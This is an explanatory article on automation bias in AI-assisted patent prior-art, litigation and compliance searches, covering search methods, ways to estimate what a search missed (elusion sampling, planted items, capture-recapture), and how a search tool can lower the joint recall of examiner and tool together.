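# Automation bias in AI-assisted prior-art and compliance search

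## What are prior-art and compliance searches, and what is automation bias?

A prior-art search is a search for earlier documents that would stop an invention from earning a patent. Prior art is everything made public before a patent application's relevant date (usually the filing date), and patent offices judge an invention's novelty and obviousness against it. Lawyers, auditors and compliance staff run similar searches, going through large collections for the few documents that would change a decision. Many of these people now start with an AI search tool, which uses a trained model to retrieve, rank or flag documents for a person to review. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount, or not seek, evidence against it. Researchers studied it in cockpits and control rooms long before patent examiners had such tools.

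### One application, from claims to first decision

Suppose an inventor applies to patent a bicycle helmet whose rear light brightens when the rider slows down. The application's specification describes the helmet and how to make it, and its claims set the boundaries of what the owner could forbid others to make or sell. Claim 1 covers a helmet with a light, a sensor that detects deceleration, and a circuit that brightens the light when the sensor responds. The wording of that claim determines what the searcher looks for.

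In the United States, the application goes to the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which received about 527,000 new applications in fiscal year 2024 and employed 8,944 examiners at the end of that year. These figures come from *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Contractors first classify the application by technology so that it goes to an examiner with the right expertise. The examiner reads the claims and searches American and foreign patents, patent applications and scientific literature. The examiner then sends the first office action, a letter that gives the decision and the reasons for it. After a rejection, the applicant can amend the claims or argue, and the examiner reviews the case again.

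Two of the legal tests, novelty and obviousness, depend on the search. A claim fails the novelty test if a single earlier document discloses every element of it. It fails the obviousness test if a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found it an obvious step from what was already known, and the examiner may combine several documents to show this.

Suppose a Japanese application from the 1990s describes "protective headgear" for motorcyclists, with a "lamp" that grows brighter when an "inertia switch" closes. That document alone contains all of claim 1. If the examiner finds it, the applicant has to narrow the claim or give it up. If the examiner misses it and has no other reason to reject the claim, the USPTO grants a patent that is invalid from the start, and the owner can use it to keep competitors out for up to 20 years. Anyone can check a rejection by opening the document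 it cites, but a grant is harder to check because the file looks much the same whether no such document exists or the examiner failed to find it.

Someone, typically a company accused of infringing the patent, may later find the headgear application and challenge the patent in court or before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the USPTO. But fewer than 1 percent of patents are challenged before the Board, according to GAO. The USPTO studied those cases and found that in most of them the examiner had not seen the prior art that the challenger used. Challenged patents are an unusual group, so they can't be used to estimate a general error rate, but they do show that the documents existed and that a searcher with more money and time could find them.

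Patent examiners have little time to search. GAO reports in one passage that search takes approximately 40 percent of examiners' time, and in another that it takes about half of an average 20 hours per application, which comes to eight to ten hours. The time allowed per application varies with technology and seniority. The same examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for satellite communications. GAO also held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners, and in most of the groups examiners said they often run out of time to complete a thorough search. These are self-reports, and examiners who want more time have a reason to make them, but the collection they search has certainly grown. The USPTO had issued just under 9 million patents by the start of 2015 and more than 12 million by 2024, and examiners also search foreign patents and journals.

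Amendments increase the time pressure on examiners. If the helmet's inventor adds a wireless link to the bicycle's brake lever, the examiner has to do a partly new search, but the USPTO gives much less credit for this later work than for the first action. One examiner told GAO they had four hours for a final rejection.

### The same shape in litigation, audit and compliance

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Its lawyers go through emails, contracts and messages, sometimes millions of them, to find these documents. An auditor looks through a company's ledgers and contracts for any entry that makes the accounts wrong. A compliance officer checks transactions, communications or supplier records against a rule, such as a ban on dealing with a sanctioned firm.

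These jobs share the features that make patent search hard. The collection is large, the items that matter are usually few, and a miss can do far more harm than a false lead. Above all, searchers get no signal when they miss something. An email that would have proved the other side's case stays in the archive, and an auditor who missed a bad entry signs the accounts as confidently as if there were none.

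These searches also differ in how much they need to find. An examiner who wants to reject claim 1 can stop at the headgear document, since one document is enough, whereas a litigation team generally has to find most of what is relevant. An auditor can often test a sample instead of reading everything. A result from one field may therefore not hold in another, even where the software is nearly the same.

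### Three ways to search

A keyword search for "helmet AND light AND accelerometer" returns the documents that contain all three words. The method is transparent even when it fails, since the search misses the headgear application because none of those words appear in it. To find it, a searcher has to think of "headgear", "lamp" and "inertia switch". According to GAO's summary of the USPTO's study of challenged patents, examiners had likely missed the art because the technologies and terminology were unfamiliar.

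Classification search does not depend on a document's wording. Patent offices sort documents into narrow technical categories, and an examiner can go through a whole category, such as helmet accessories, whatever terms the documents use. This works only if each document has been put in the right category, and the headgear application might be classified under vehicle signalling. Such errors accumulate, because a misclassified application that becomes a patent is then prior art in the wrong category, so examiners who need it do not see it and it clutters other examiners' searches.

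Similarity search compares meaning, or an approximation of it. A trained model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. The software does the same with the examiner's query, which can be a claim, a paragraph or an entire document, and then ranks the collection by closeness. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

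similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls towards 0 as they diverge. "Protective headgear with a lamp" can therefore score as similar to "helmet with a light" even though the phrases share few words. The USPTO's "More Like This" feature is a tool of this kind. The examiner picks a document, and the software recommends similar ones.

Similarity search can also miss relevant documents. If the crucial disclosure is one sentence in a sixty-page specification about something else, a single vector for the whole document may hardly reflect it. Similarity search also returns its twenty nearest documents whether or not any of them is relevant, whereas a keyword query that fails completely returns nothing, which at least prompts the searcher to try other words.

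### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a search did. Recall is the share of all relevant items in a collection that a search finds. Precision is the share of the items found that are relevant. Suppose ten documents in the world bear on the helmet claim, and an AI search tool returns twenty documents, eight of which are among those ten:

recall = 8 / 10 = 80%

precision = 8 / 20 = 40%

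The examiner can work out the precision by reading the twenty documents, but can only estimate the recall, because its denominator includes relevant documents that nobody has found. Recall also counts every relevant document equally. If the headgear application is one of the two missing documents, the tool still has 80 percent recall, but the examiner grants an invalid claim.

### Automation bias and its two errors

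Researchers divide errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it. The helmet examiner sees nothing about motorcycles in the tool's list, assumes the list is complete, skips the vehicle signalling category they would otherwise have searched next, and never finds the headgear application. A commission error is accepting something wrong because the tool suggested it. The tool ranks a bicycle lamp first and highlights the words "brightens automatically". The examiner cites it against claim 1, although the lamp responds to darkness rather than braking.

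A commission error is easier to catch than an omission because the applicant will read the cited document and object. Nobody has the same reason to object to an omission, and the applicant has the least reason, having just received a patent.

The word "because" matters in both definitions. An examiner who misses a document that the tool also missed has not necessarily made an omission error, since they might have missed it unaided. Establishing automation bias therefore requires knowing what people find without the tool. It also requires a standard for relying "too heavily". In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of military decision-making, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) sensibly define the bias as monitoring the technology less than its accuracy or the importance of the task warrants. By that standard, an examiner who trusts a nearly perfect tool on a minor point is behaving reasonably.

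### From control rooms to the International AI Safety Report

The worry is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where engineers had automated the routine work and left people to watch for trouble. She argued that people are bad at this task. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Engineers therefore add an automatic alarm, but Bainbridge wrote that operators will not notice when the alarm itself fails if the automation has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

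Examiners can look elsewhere at any time instead of relying on one display, which makes the problem milder in search than in a control room. But errors can be harder to discover in search, because a fault in a chemical plant tends to become apparent eventually, while a missed document may never come to light. Bainbridge's point about long periods of reliable operation applies to both settings. When a tool has returned useful documents for months, its user has little reason to check what it leaves out.

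In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the empirical work on automation bias and on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model that explained both through attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. An examiner with eight to ten hours for a search and an office action to write is plausibly in that position, though the review was not about examiners.

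The most prominent recent account of automation bias is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. They treat the bias as a risk to human autonomy because it discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves. They note that in aviation and task monitoring it led people both to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to act on its bad advice. They also find evidence of the bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and say that its size and persistence vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. They attribute it to missed cues, a belief that the system's judgement is superior, and above all the human preference for mental shortcuts. They also cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6 percent after three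 months of working with it. That is a loss of skill rather than over-trust in a tool during use, but a search team has reason to care about both.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a task close to compliance work. In it, 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions and randomly varied whether the first three of ten were right or wrong, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether good work earned a bonus. Requiring corrections made people more likely to let wrong figures stand. Participants sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts did, and the bonus had no consistent effect.

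This is good evidence of commission errors. It bears much less on omission errors, because each participant could compare the suggested figure with the table it came from. Nobody had to search a collection for something the AI had left out, which is the harder part of an examiner's job.

### Ignoring a good tool

People also make the opposite error of rejecting an algorithm that forecasts better than a person does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this error in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they may avoid the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human. In patent search, an examiner with algorithm aversion might get one page of irrelevant results, stop opening the tool's lists, and so miss a decisive document ranked fourth on a later one.

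Aversion is different from low automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that a person without the bias need not distrust the machine, and may rely on it as much as its record justifies. They tested for both aversion and automation bias in one exercise. In it, 236 cadets at the West Point military academy and a comparable group from the general public identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's, but the study's design could not show whether their training was the reason.

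Both failures make examiners' opinions of their tools hard to interpret. USPTO examiners complained in surveys that the AI tools they had at the time prolonged their work and were not yet useful, which could have been aversion or an accurate assessment of the software.

Suppose the examiner, searching unaided, would have found six of the ten relevant documents, including the headgear application, which was the one that mattered. With the tool, the same examiner reads its list carefully, finds eight, and stops, but misses that application. How much the tool finds differs from how much the person and the tool find together, and both differ from how hard the person still looks for what the tool left out. A developer who reports a tool's recall has measured only the first of these, which leaves open whether the tool changes what people miss as well as how much they find.

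## How can anyone tell what a search has missed?

In the late 1970s, lawyers defending a $237 million suit over the building of San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system searched their evidence with STAIRS, an IBM program that could find any word in any document. They said they needed at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to each question, and they kept searching until they believed they had them. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, found that the lawyers had retrieved about 20 percent.

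The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned them into queries. A lawyer read the results, rated each document "vital", "satisfactory", "marginally relevant" or "irrelevant", and could ask the paralegals to search again as often as necessary. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents.

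Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. The lawyers could not read the whole collection, so the researchers built subsets that were likely to contain many of these documents. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains that if a query required four terms, they took the documents that contained three of them but not the fourth, then repeated the process with synonyms. They sent random samples from these subsets to the lawyers, who did not know that the samples came from outside their own search results. Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, recall averaged 20 percent and ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 percent. These figures are upper bounds, because relevant documents outside the subsets were not counted.

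The missed documents used different words from the searches. The lawyers had searched for an "accident", but people who might have been to blame for it wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Documents about a device called "trap correction" also called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent over 40 hours tracing the names for that one device and stopped because they ran out of time. The lawyers and paralegals had picked the documents for the database themselves over a year, so they had seen them all before.

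The lawyers could not tell from the documents they retrieved what the search had missed. On average, 79 percent of those documents were relevant, which made the search look good. Blair uses the information scientist Don Swanson's term "fallacy of abundance" for the illusion that little remains hidden when a search finds a lot. This is a plausible but unproven explanation for why the lawyers were satisfied. Blair and Maron checked whether precision was higher for the requests that satisfied the lawyers at the first attempt, and the difference (85 percent against 79) was not statistically significant.

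STAIRS matched words, and a modern similarity search would probably catch some of those synonyms, so the 20 percent isn't a reliable forecast for current tools. The computer scientist Gerard Salton argued that it was a respectable score for a working system of the time. The more durable finding is that the lawyers believed their recall was much higher than it was, since that gap didn't depend on how the software worked. The helmet tool's eight relevant documents would be 80 percent of the total if ten existed but only 20 percent if forty did, and the examiner would see the same list in both cases. Any estimate of recall therefore needs information from outside the search.

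### Reference sets

The usual source of that information is a reference set, a list of items that the evaluator treats as relevant when calculating recall. For the earliest test collections, people judged every document against every query. This became impossible as collections grew, so TREC, a long-running American series of search evaluations, introduced pooling. The organisers run several search systems on the same query, combine the top results from each, and ask people to judge only those results. All other documents count as irrelevant.

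Pooling works if the systems are varied and the organisers go deep enough into their results. It can be unfair to a new kind of system that finds relevant documents the others missed. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) raises this worry about neural networks, which in one TREC exercise were more likely than traditional systems to be the only ones to find a relevant document. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), however, reports that one old pooled collection still scored neural systems fairly.

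The size of the problem seems to depend on the collection. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) describes an experiment with six families of search model and four datasets. For one family at a time, the researchers counted every document that only that family had found as irrelevant. This put pairs of models in the wrong order 10 times on one dataset, 8 times on another, once on a third and never on the fourth. Judging the newly found documents removed all 19 errors, but this repair requires new judgments whenever a new system arrives.

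Patent researchers can use a list that is easier to obtain, the documents cited in the files of past applications. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) compares 22 models on 46,069 queries this way. *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback* (2026) uses 38,397 search reports from the Japan Patent Office. It improves on recall alone by also recording how many documents each query returns, since a citation buried among tens of thousands of results is no use. But both papers still measure success by whether a search finds documents that somebody cited.

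Examiners' citations leave out whatever the examiners didn't find and whatever they had no reason to look for once they could reject the claim. *Multiple Retrieval Models and Regression Models for Prior Art Search* (2009), an entry in a European prior-art competition, points out that an examiner who finds one or two good journal articles may search the patent database only for minor details, in which case a test built from patent citations lacks the patents the examiner could have found.

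Helmers, Horn and colleagues (2019), in *Automating the search for a patent's prior art*, tried to measure how incomplete citations are. They paired each of ten medical patent documents with the patents it cited and with uncited patents that had high, medium or low text similarity to it. A patent attorney judged all 450 pairs. She considered 83 relevant, and 18 of those were not among the citations, so the citations had a recall of 78 percent. Their precision was only 43 percent, partly because American applicants must submit background documents, which lengthen the citation lists. One missed pair consisted of two patents describing a rigid bar for joining vertebrae, called a "connecting bar" in one and an "elongate fusion member" in the other.

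The 78 percent is probably too high, because the attorney could judge only the 450 pairs the researchers gave her, and any relevant patents outside those pairs went uncounted. The figure also reflects one firm's judgment about ten patents in one field. Still, this small check found that more than a fifth of the relevant documents were missing from a list that other researchers treat as ground truth.

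The omissions distort comparisons between tools. Suppose the unaided search found six of the ten relevant documents, and the helmet examiner cites those six. Tool A returns eight of the ten, including five that the examiner cited. Tool B returns only the six cited documents. Scored against the citations, tool A has a recall of 83 percent and tool B 100 percent, but their true recall is 80 and 60 percent. The three relevant documents that tool A found and the examiner missed also lower its measured precision, because they count as errors. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) similarly argues that a paper recommender scored against an incomplete status quo can never do better than that status quo.

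This gets worse once examiners begin their searches with an AI tool. If they cite mostly what the tool returned, the next reference set will consist largely of the tool's results, and the tool will score well on that set even if it misses relevant documents.

### Sampling what the search left behind

Elusion sampling does without a list. The evaluator draws a random sample from the documents that the search left behind and asks someone to read it. The share that turn out to be relevant is the elusion rate. Suppose a search of 100,000 documents retrieves 2,000, of which 800 are relevant. A reviewer reads a random 1,500 of the other 98,000 and finds three relevant ones:

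elusion rate = 3 / 1,500 = 0.2%

estimated misses = 0.002 × 98,000 = 196

estimated recall = 800 / (800 + 196) ≈ 80%

An estimate based on three relevant documents is imprecise, because another random sample of 1,500 might easily have held one or six. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 3 in 1,500 runs from about 0.04 to 0.58 percent, which corresponds to between 40 and 570 missed documents. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 58 to 95 percent, so a legal team aiming for 75 percent could not tell from this sample whether it had succeeded.

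The elusion rate is precise here, with an interval barely half a percentage point wide, but that doesn't make the recall estimate precise. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among litigation specialists on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points on the elusion rate. But 2 percent of 98,000 documents is 1,960, more than twice the number of relevant documents the search found. (The real margin is narrower when relevant documents are rare, but the 2-point figure doesn't show by how much.) *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately such samples can estimate recall.

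If the reviewer had found no relevant documents in the 1,500, estimated recall would have been 100 percent, although the pile could still have held up to about 240 relevant documents and true recall could have been as low as 77 percent. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, argues that people who evaluate their own search and report only a single figure have a perverse incentive to use a small sample, since it is less likely to contain a relevant document that the search missed. He also found that small samples can inflate the estimate on average. In one scenario, true recall was 25 percent and the average estimate was 31 percent. The remedy is to report a confidence interval calculated with a method suited to rare items.

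As a control in their study, Blair and Maron also sampled at random from the whole STAIRS collection and found no missed relevant documents. An evaluator who had relied on that sample would have put recall at 100 percent.

The difficulty is extreme in patent search. If a search has missed two relevant documents among 12 million patents, an evaluator would have to read about 3.5 million patents at random for an even chance of finding at least one. Elusion sampling suits a lawsuit with thousands of relevant emails, but it is almost no help in detecting a lone Japanese headgear application or a rare failure in a large set of AI transcripts.

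An elusion sample can also miss reviewers' errors. In technology-assisted review, software learns from reviewers' decisions which documents to show them next, and evaluators often sample only the documents that no person read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for litigation specialists, gives a hypothetical example with 5 million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software never shows them the remaining 4 million. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, which would put recall at 76 percent. Samples from the other two groups then show that the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant documents and wrongly accepted 25,000 irrelevant ones, so recall is actually 37 percent.

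The author advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who gain when a defendant's search looks poor, and he picked his own numbers. But the error also occurs in practice. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, reports on a June 2026 test by the law firm Redgrave, in which a 24-person team reviewed 45,004 documents from an opioid archive with software of this kind. An elusion sample, drawn from the unread documents, contained nothing relevant and put recall at 100 percent, according to the passage ACEDS quotes from the study. A blinded expert who judged a random sample of the entire collection put it at 64 percent. The reviewers had seen relevant documents and marked them irrelevant. The elusion sample could not detect those mistakes, so its figure measures how much the tool found, not how much the tool and the reviewers found together.

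### Planting known items

An evaluator can also check whether the search finds documents they already know to be relevant. Reviewers of scientific literature do this routinely. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* reports 96.7 percent comprehensiveness because its search retrieved 29 of 30 important articles that the reviewers had listed as a benchmark. However, the reviewers had revised their search terms until the benchmark articles came up, so the 96.7 percent applies only to those 30 articles and can't be assumed for articles the reviewers didn't know about.

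Teams can also explain misses away. In *Are greenhouse gas fluxes lower from ley or perennial fallow*, a plan for a review of farmed organic soils, the search missed an article in Danish and a German researcher's thesis. The thesis contained all the search terms, but Google Scholar did not rank it among the first 300 results. The team gave a reason for each miss and did not change the search. Each reason may be sound, but testing a search is of little use if no result would lead anyone to change it.

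Planting is a stricter version, because the searcher doesn't know which documents are the test. Unlike a reference set or an elusion sample, it can also measure how hard a person still looks for what the tool left out. An evaluator could remove the headgear application from the tool's results but leave it in the database, where a keyword or classification search would still find it. The application would then be a tool-missed item, meaning a relevant item that the tool did not return. If the examiner finds it anyway, they looked beyond the tool's results.

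An evaluator learns very little from one such trial, and even twenty leave a wide margin of error. An examiner who finds 14 of 20 planted items has a detection rate of 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 46 to 88 percent. Evaluators also need to compare the result with unaided search, since some documents are hard for anyone to find. Planted items may also be unrepresentative, because someone had to know about each one to plant it. This excludes the documents that everybody overlooks, which matter most. Prior art that challengers found years after a patent's grant would make better test items than anything an examiner found the first time.

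### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for documents. Two people search the same collection independently. The first finds *A* relevant items and the second finds *B*, and some items appear on both lists. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is:

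*N* = *A* × *B* / overlap

Suppose one search finds 20 relevant items, a second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second search found half of the first one's items. If it also found half of everything else, its 15 items are half of the total, which is 30. Together the two lists contain 25 different items, so about five are still missing.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied the technique to clinical trials published in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*. One search used the Medline database, and the other went through almost eleven years of the journal by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials in total, with a 95 percent interval from 158 to 164, and that both searches had missed only two. The conditions were favourable because the searches covered a single journal, the definition of a trial was fairly clear, and the two methods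 failed for different reasons. The hand search missed trials through human error, while the Medline search missed them because of poor indexing or uninformative abstracts.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out several conditions that the formula depends on. The evaluator must be able to match items between the lists, the population must not change between searches, and every item should be equally easy to find. Most importantly, the two sources must be independent, meaning that an item's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other.

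Now suppose the second searcher sees the first list before starting. They still find 15 items, but this time 14 of them are on the first list, because the second searcher looked in the same places as the first.

| | Second searcher works alone | Second searcher has seen the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Items found by the first and second searches | 20 and 15 | 20 and 15 |
| Items on both lists | 10 | 14 |
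| Different items found in all | 25 | 21 |
| Estimated total | 30 | about 21 |
| Apparent recall of the two searches together | 83% | 98% |
| Recall if 30 items really exist | 83% | 70% |

The two searchers have found fewer items between them, yet their work looks nearly complete. The calculated uncertainty also shrinks, so the evaluator becomes more confident in a less accurate estimate. By the method that Spoor and colleagues recommend for small samples, the 95 percent interval for the total is roughly 23 to 36 in the first case and 20 to 23 in the second.

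An office might estimate how much its searches miss by comparing an examiner's finds with an AI search tool's. But if the examiner starts from the tool's list, then the more they rely on it, the more the two sets of finds overlap and the higher recall appears. Automation bias therefore distorts the measure that might have revealed it. Having two examiners search separately doesn't solve this if both start with the same software. At least one examiner has to search without AI and finish before anyone sees the tool's results.

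Two searches can be statistically dependent even when the searchers have no contact. Documents with unusual vocabulary are hard for everyone to find, so searchers tend to find the same easy ones, and the estimated total comes out too low. The estimate can also be too high. If an examiner deliberately looks only for what the tool's list left out, the two lists will overlap little and the formula will exaggerate how much is missing. Two lists alone are not enough to detect either problem. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that count cases from hospital and other records, recommends at least three sources. Most offices, however, would struggle to pay for three independent searches of one application.

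### When assessors disagree

All four methods need someone to decide which documents are relevant. Blair and Maron's lawyers were very consistent when they unknowingly rated the same documents twice, but different people can agree less. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, observed experienced barristers reviewing documents for a lawsuit over a failed Irish insurer. The barristers worked in pairs with identical briefings, and each also reviewed some of their partner's documents as a check. Agreement ranged from 56 to 97 percent, depending on the category of document.

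Some of the disagreements went beyond borderline cases. When the researchers replaced yes-or-no judgments with a four-step scale, one pair differed by two or more steps on a fifth of the documents. In another review, one barrister was still marking over 85 percent of his documents relevant when his three colleagues, working through similar batches, had fallen to 15 percent or less. He had gradually adopted a broader idea of relevance.

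In the elusion example, a stricter reviewer who accepted only one of the three documents as relevant would raise estimated recall from 80 to 92 percent. A more lenient one who accepted six documents from the same sample would lower it to 67 percent, though the search would be unchanged. Reviewers also have a reason to be strict, since each relevant document in an elusion sample makes their own side's search look worse. Harbison and colleagues believe this is why elusion tests in their project usually gave higher recall than fuller sampling. In one category, the elusion test gave 91 percent and fuller sampling gave 59, but when a different pair of reviewers judged the elusion sample for that category, recall was 40 percent.

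Blair and Maron's precaution of hiding where a document came from removes that incentive. It also keeps reviewers from learning that an AI search tool rejected a document, which they may otherwise take as evidence that the document is irrelevant. Two reviewers may still disagree about what is relevant, so an evaluator should have at least some documents judged twice and report how much recall changes when the second reviewer's judgments are used.

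### One decisive document

Average recall can be high while many individual searches fail. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* reports that three databases together found 96 percent of the references across a set of medical reviews, but that an individual review had about a one in three chance of missing more than 5 percent of its references. In *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, the best of three search filters retrieved 98 percent of 1,456 known trials but missed at least one trial in 19 of 105 reviews.

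Average recall is even less informative about an individual patent search. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, the median query has one relevant document, so recall for such a query is either 100 percent or zero. If every query had only one, an average recall of 90 percent would mean that one search in ten missed the only relevant document.

The documents also differ in importance. The STAIRS lawyers wanted 75 percent of the relevant documents but, Blair adds, 100 percent of the vital ones. For claims like the helmet's, the most useful figure would be the share of applications in which the search finds at least one document that defeats the claim. An evaluator can calculate it only for applications where somebody has already found such a document by other means.

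## How can a useful search tool make a person miss more?

An examiner who uses an AI search tool can reach a relevant document in two ways. Either the tool shows it and the examiner accepts it as relevant, or the tool misses it and the examiner finds it anyway. Let *t* be the tool's recall, *a* the chance that the examiner accepts a relevant document the tool shows, and *u* the chance that the examiner still finds a tool-missed one. The share of relevant documents that the two find together is:

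joint recall = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *u*

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses the same equation, written for misses instead of finds, to analyse breast screening with software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays. The search numbers below are invented to illustrate the equation.

Suppose the examiner finds 60 percent of relevant documents unaided, as the helmet examiner did, and accepts 95 percent of the relevant ones a tool shows. If there are 1,000 relevant documents across many applications, a tool with 70 percent recall shows 700 of them, and the examiner accepts 665. If the examiner searches for the other 300 as hard as before and finds 180, joint recall is 84.5 percent. If the examiner has mostly stopped looking and finds only 60, joint recall is 72.5 percent. That is still better than the unaided 60 percent,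 but only about half the improvement the tool could have brought.

| Tool's recall (*t*) | Tool-missed items the person still finds (*u*) | Joint recall | Change from 60% unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 84.5% | +24.5 points |
| 70% | 20% | 72.5% | +12.5 points |
| 50% | 60% | 77.5% | +17.5 points |
| 50% | 20% | 57.5% | −2.5 points |

In the last row, the examiner would have done better without the tool. For a tool with 50 percent recall, the break-even point is *u* = 25 percent. Above a recall of about 63 percent, the tool's results alone bring the examiner to 60 percent, so reduced effort cannot make the average worse than unaided search. It can still cause the examiner to miss particular documents that they would have found without the tool.

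A better tool can also make the overall search worse. If an office replaces the 50 percent tool with the 70 percent one, and examiners respond by no longer looking elsewhere, joint recall falls from 77.5 to 72.5 percent. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers who notice that an upgrade has made the software more dependable may unconsciously pay less attention. A buyer who compares only the two tools' recall would not see this drop.

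### Hard documents and reduced effort

The documents a tool misses may be hard for everyone to find, so a low *u* does not prove that examiners have stopped trying. Suppose again that the tool has 70 percent recall and that examiners using it find 20 percent of what it misses. If unaided examiners find 60 percent of those documents, the tool has lowered *u* by 40 points and joint recall by 12. But unaided examiners might find 75 percent of the documents the tool would have shown and only 25 percent of the ones it misses. Their overall recall would still be 60 percent, but the tool would have lowered *u* by only 5 points and joint recall by 1.5.

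Automation bias can therefore only be a fall in *u* compared with unaided search for the same items the tool missed. People may also miss more when the software fails because those cases are harder. Strigini and colleagues warn anyone measuring the software's influence from experimental data that a group of X-rays may contain easy cancers that both reader and machine tend to catch and difficult ones that both tend to miss, without either influencing the other.

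A tool also helps less when it tends to miss the same documents as examiners. Suppose a tool has 50 percent recall, and unaided examiners find 90 percent of the documents it returns and 30 percent of those it misses. Even if examiners search as hard as before, the tool raises joint recall only from 60 to 62.5 percent. If complacency lowers *u*, the share of the tool's missed documents that examiners find, from 30 to 25 percent, the gain disappears.

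Improving a tool on cases its users already catch may barely reduce what they miss. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with breast-screening numbers that they invented but describe as realistic. Easy cancers are nine times as common as difficult ones, and readers using the software miss 18.9 percent of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by a factor of ten lowers that figure only to 18.7 percent, because readers catch most easy cancers even when the software misses them. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1 percent.

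In patent search, some documents are hard for a tool to find because they come from another field. Icon Health and Fitness owned a patent on a treadmill with a folding base and a gas spring that helped hold the base upright. When the patent office re-examined it, the examiner rejected all but one of the claims by combining an advertisement from a company called Damark with a patent to an inventor named Teague, according to Filewrapper's *Federal Circuit* (2007), a summary of the case. Icon argued that Teague's invention, a folding bed, was irrelevant to a treadmill. *In re Icon Health* records that the office's appeal board disagreed because both inventions had to hold a folding mechanism stable. The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents, upheld the rejection in 2007.

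The case predates today's AI search tools, but it illustrates a problem with searching by similarity. A claim about treadmills is most similar to other documents about treadmills, so those are what the tool lists. A person who asks what else folds up and has to stay up might think of beds, but only if they are still thinking about the problem after going through the tool's results.

Ayaou, Cavallucci and Chibane (2025), in *DAPFAM*, measured how much worse search software does when the cited patent comes from a different field. They tested whether search methods could find the patents cited against 1,247 inventions in a collection of about 45,000. They counted two patents as being in the same field if they shared a broad class in the international patent classification, which puts furniture in A47 and sports equipment in A63. The best method, which combined word matching and similarity search,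 placed 51 percent of the cited same-field patents in its first 100 results, but only 17 percent of those from other fields. Similarity search clearly beat word matching within a field, but hardly did so across fields.

The cross-field figure covers only documents that somebody had found and cited, so it may well overstate the model's performance. But Ayaou and colleagues used a single general-purpose language model, and a stronger one might narrow the gap. Their results don't show whether people also do worse across fields. If people do, part of a low *u* on such documents reflects the difficulty of finding them. Otherwise, these are the documents where giving up an examiner's own search does the most harm.

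### Stopping early

Under the European Patent Office's guidelines on *Search strategy*, patent examiners may end a search once the chance of finding more relevant prior art is very low compared with the work involved, or once they have a document that clearly destroys the novelty of the whole invention. An examiner who gets such a document from an AI tool in five minutes loses nothing by ending the search.

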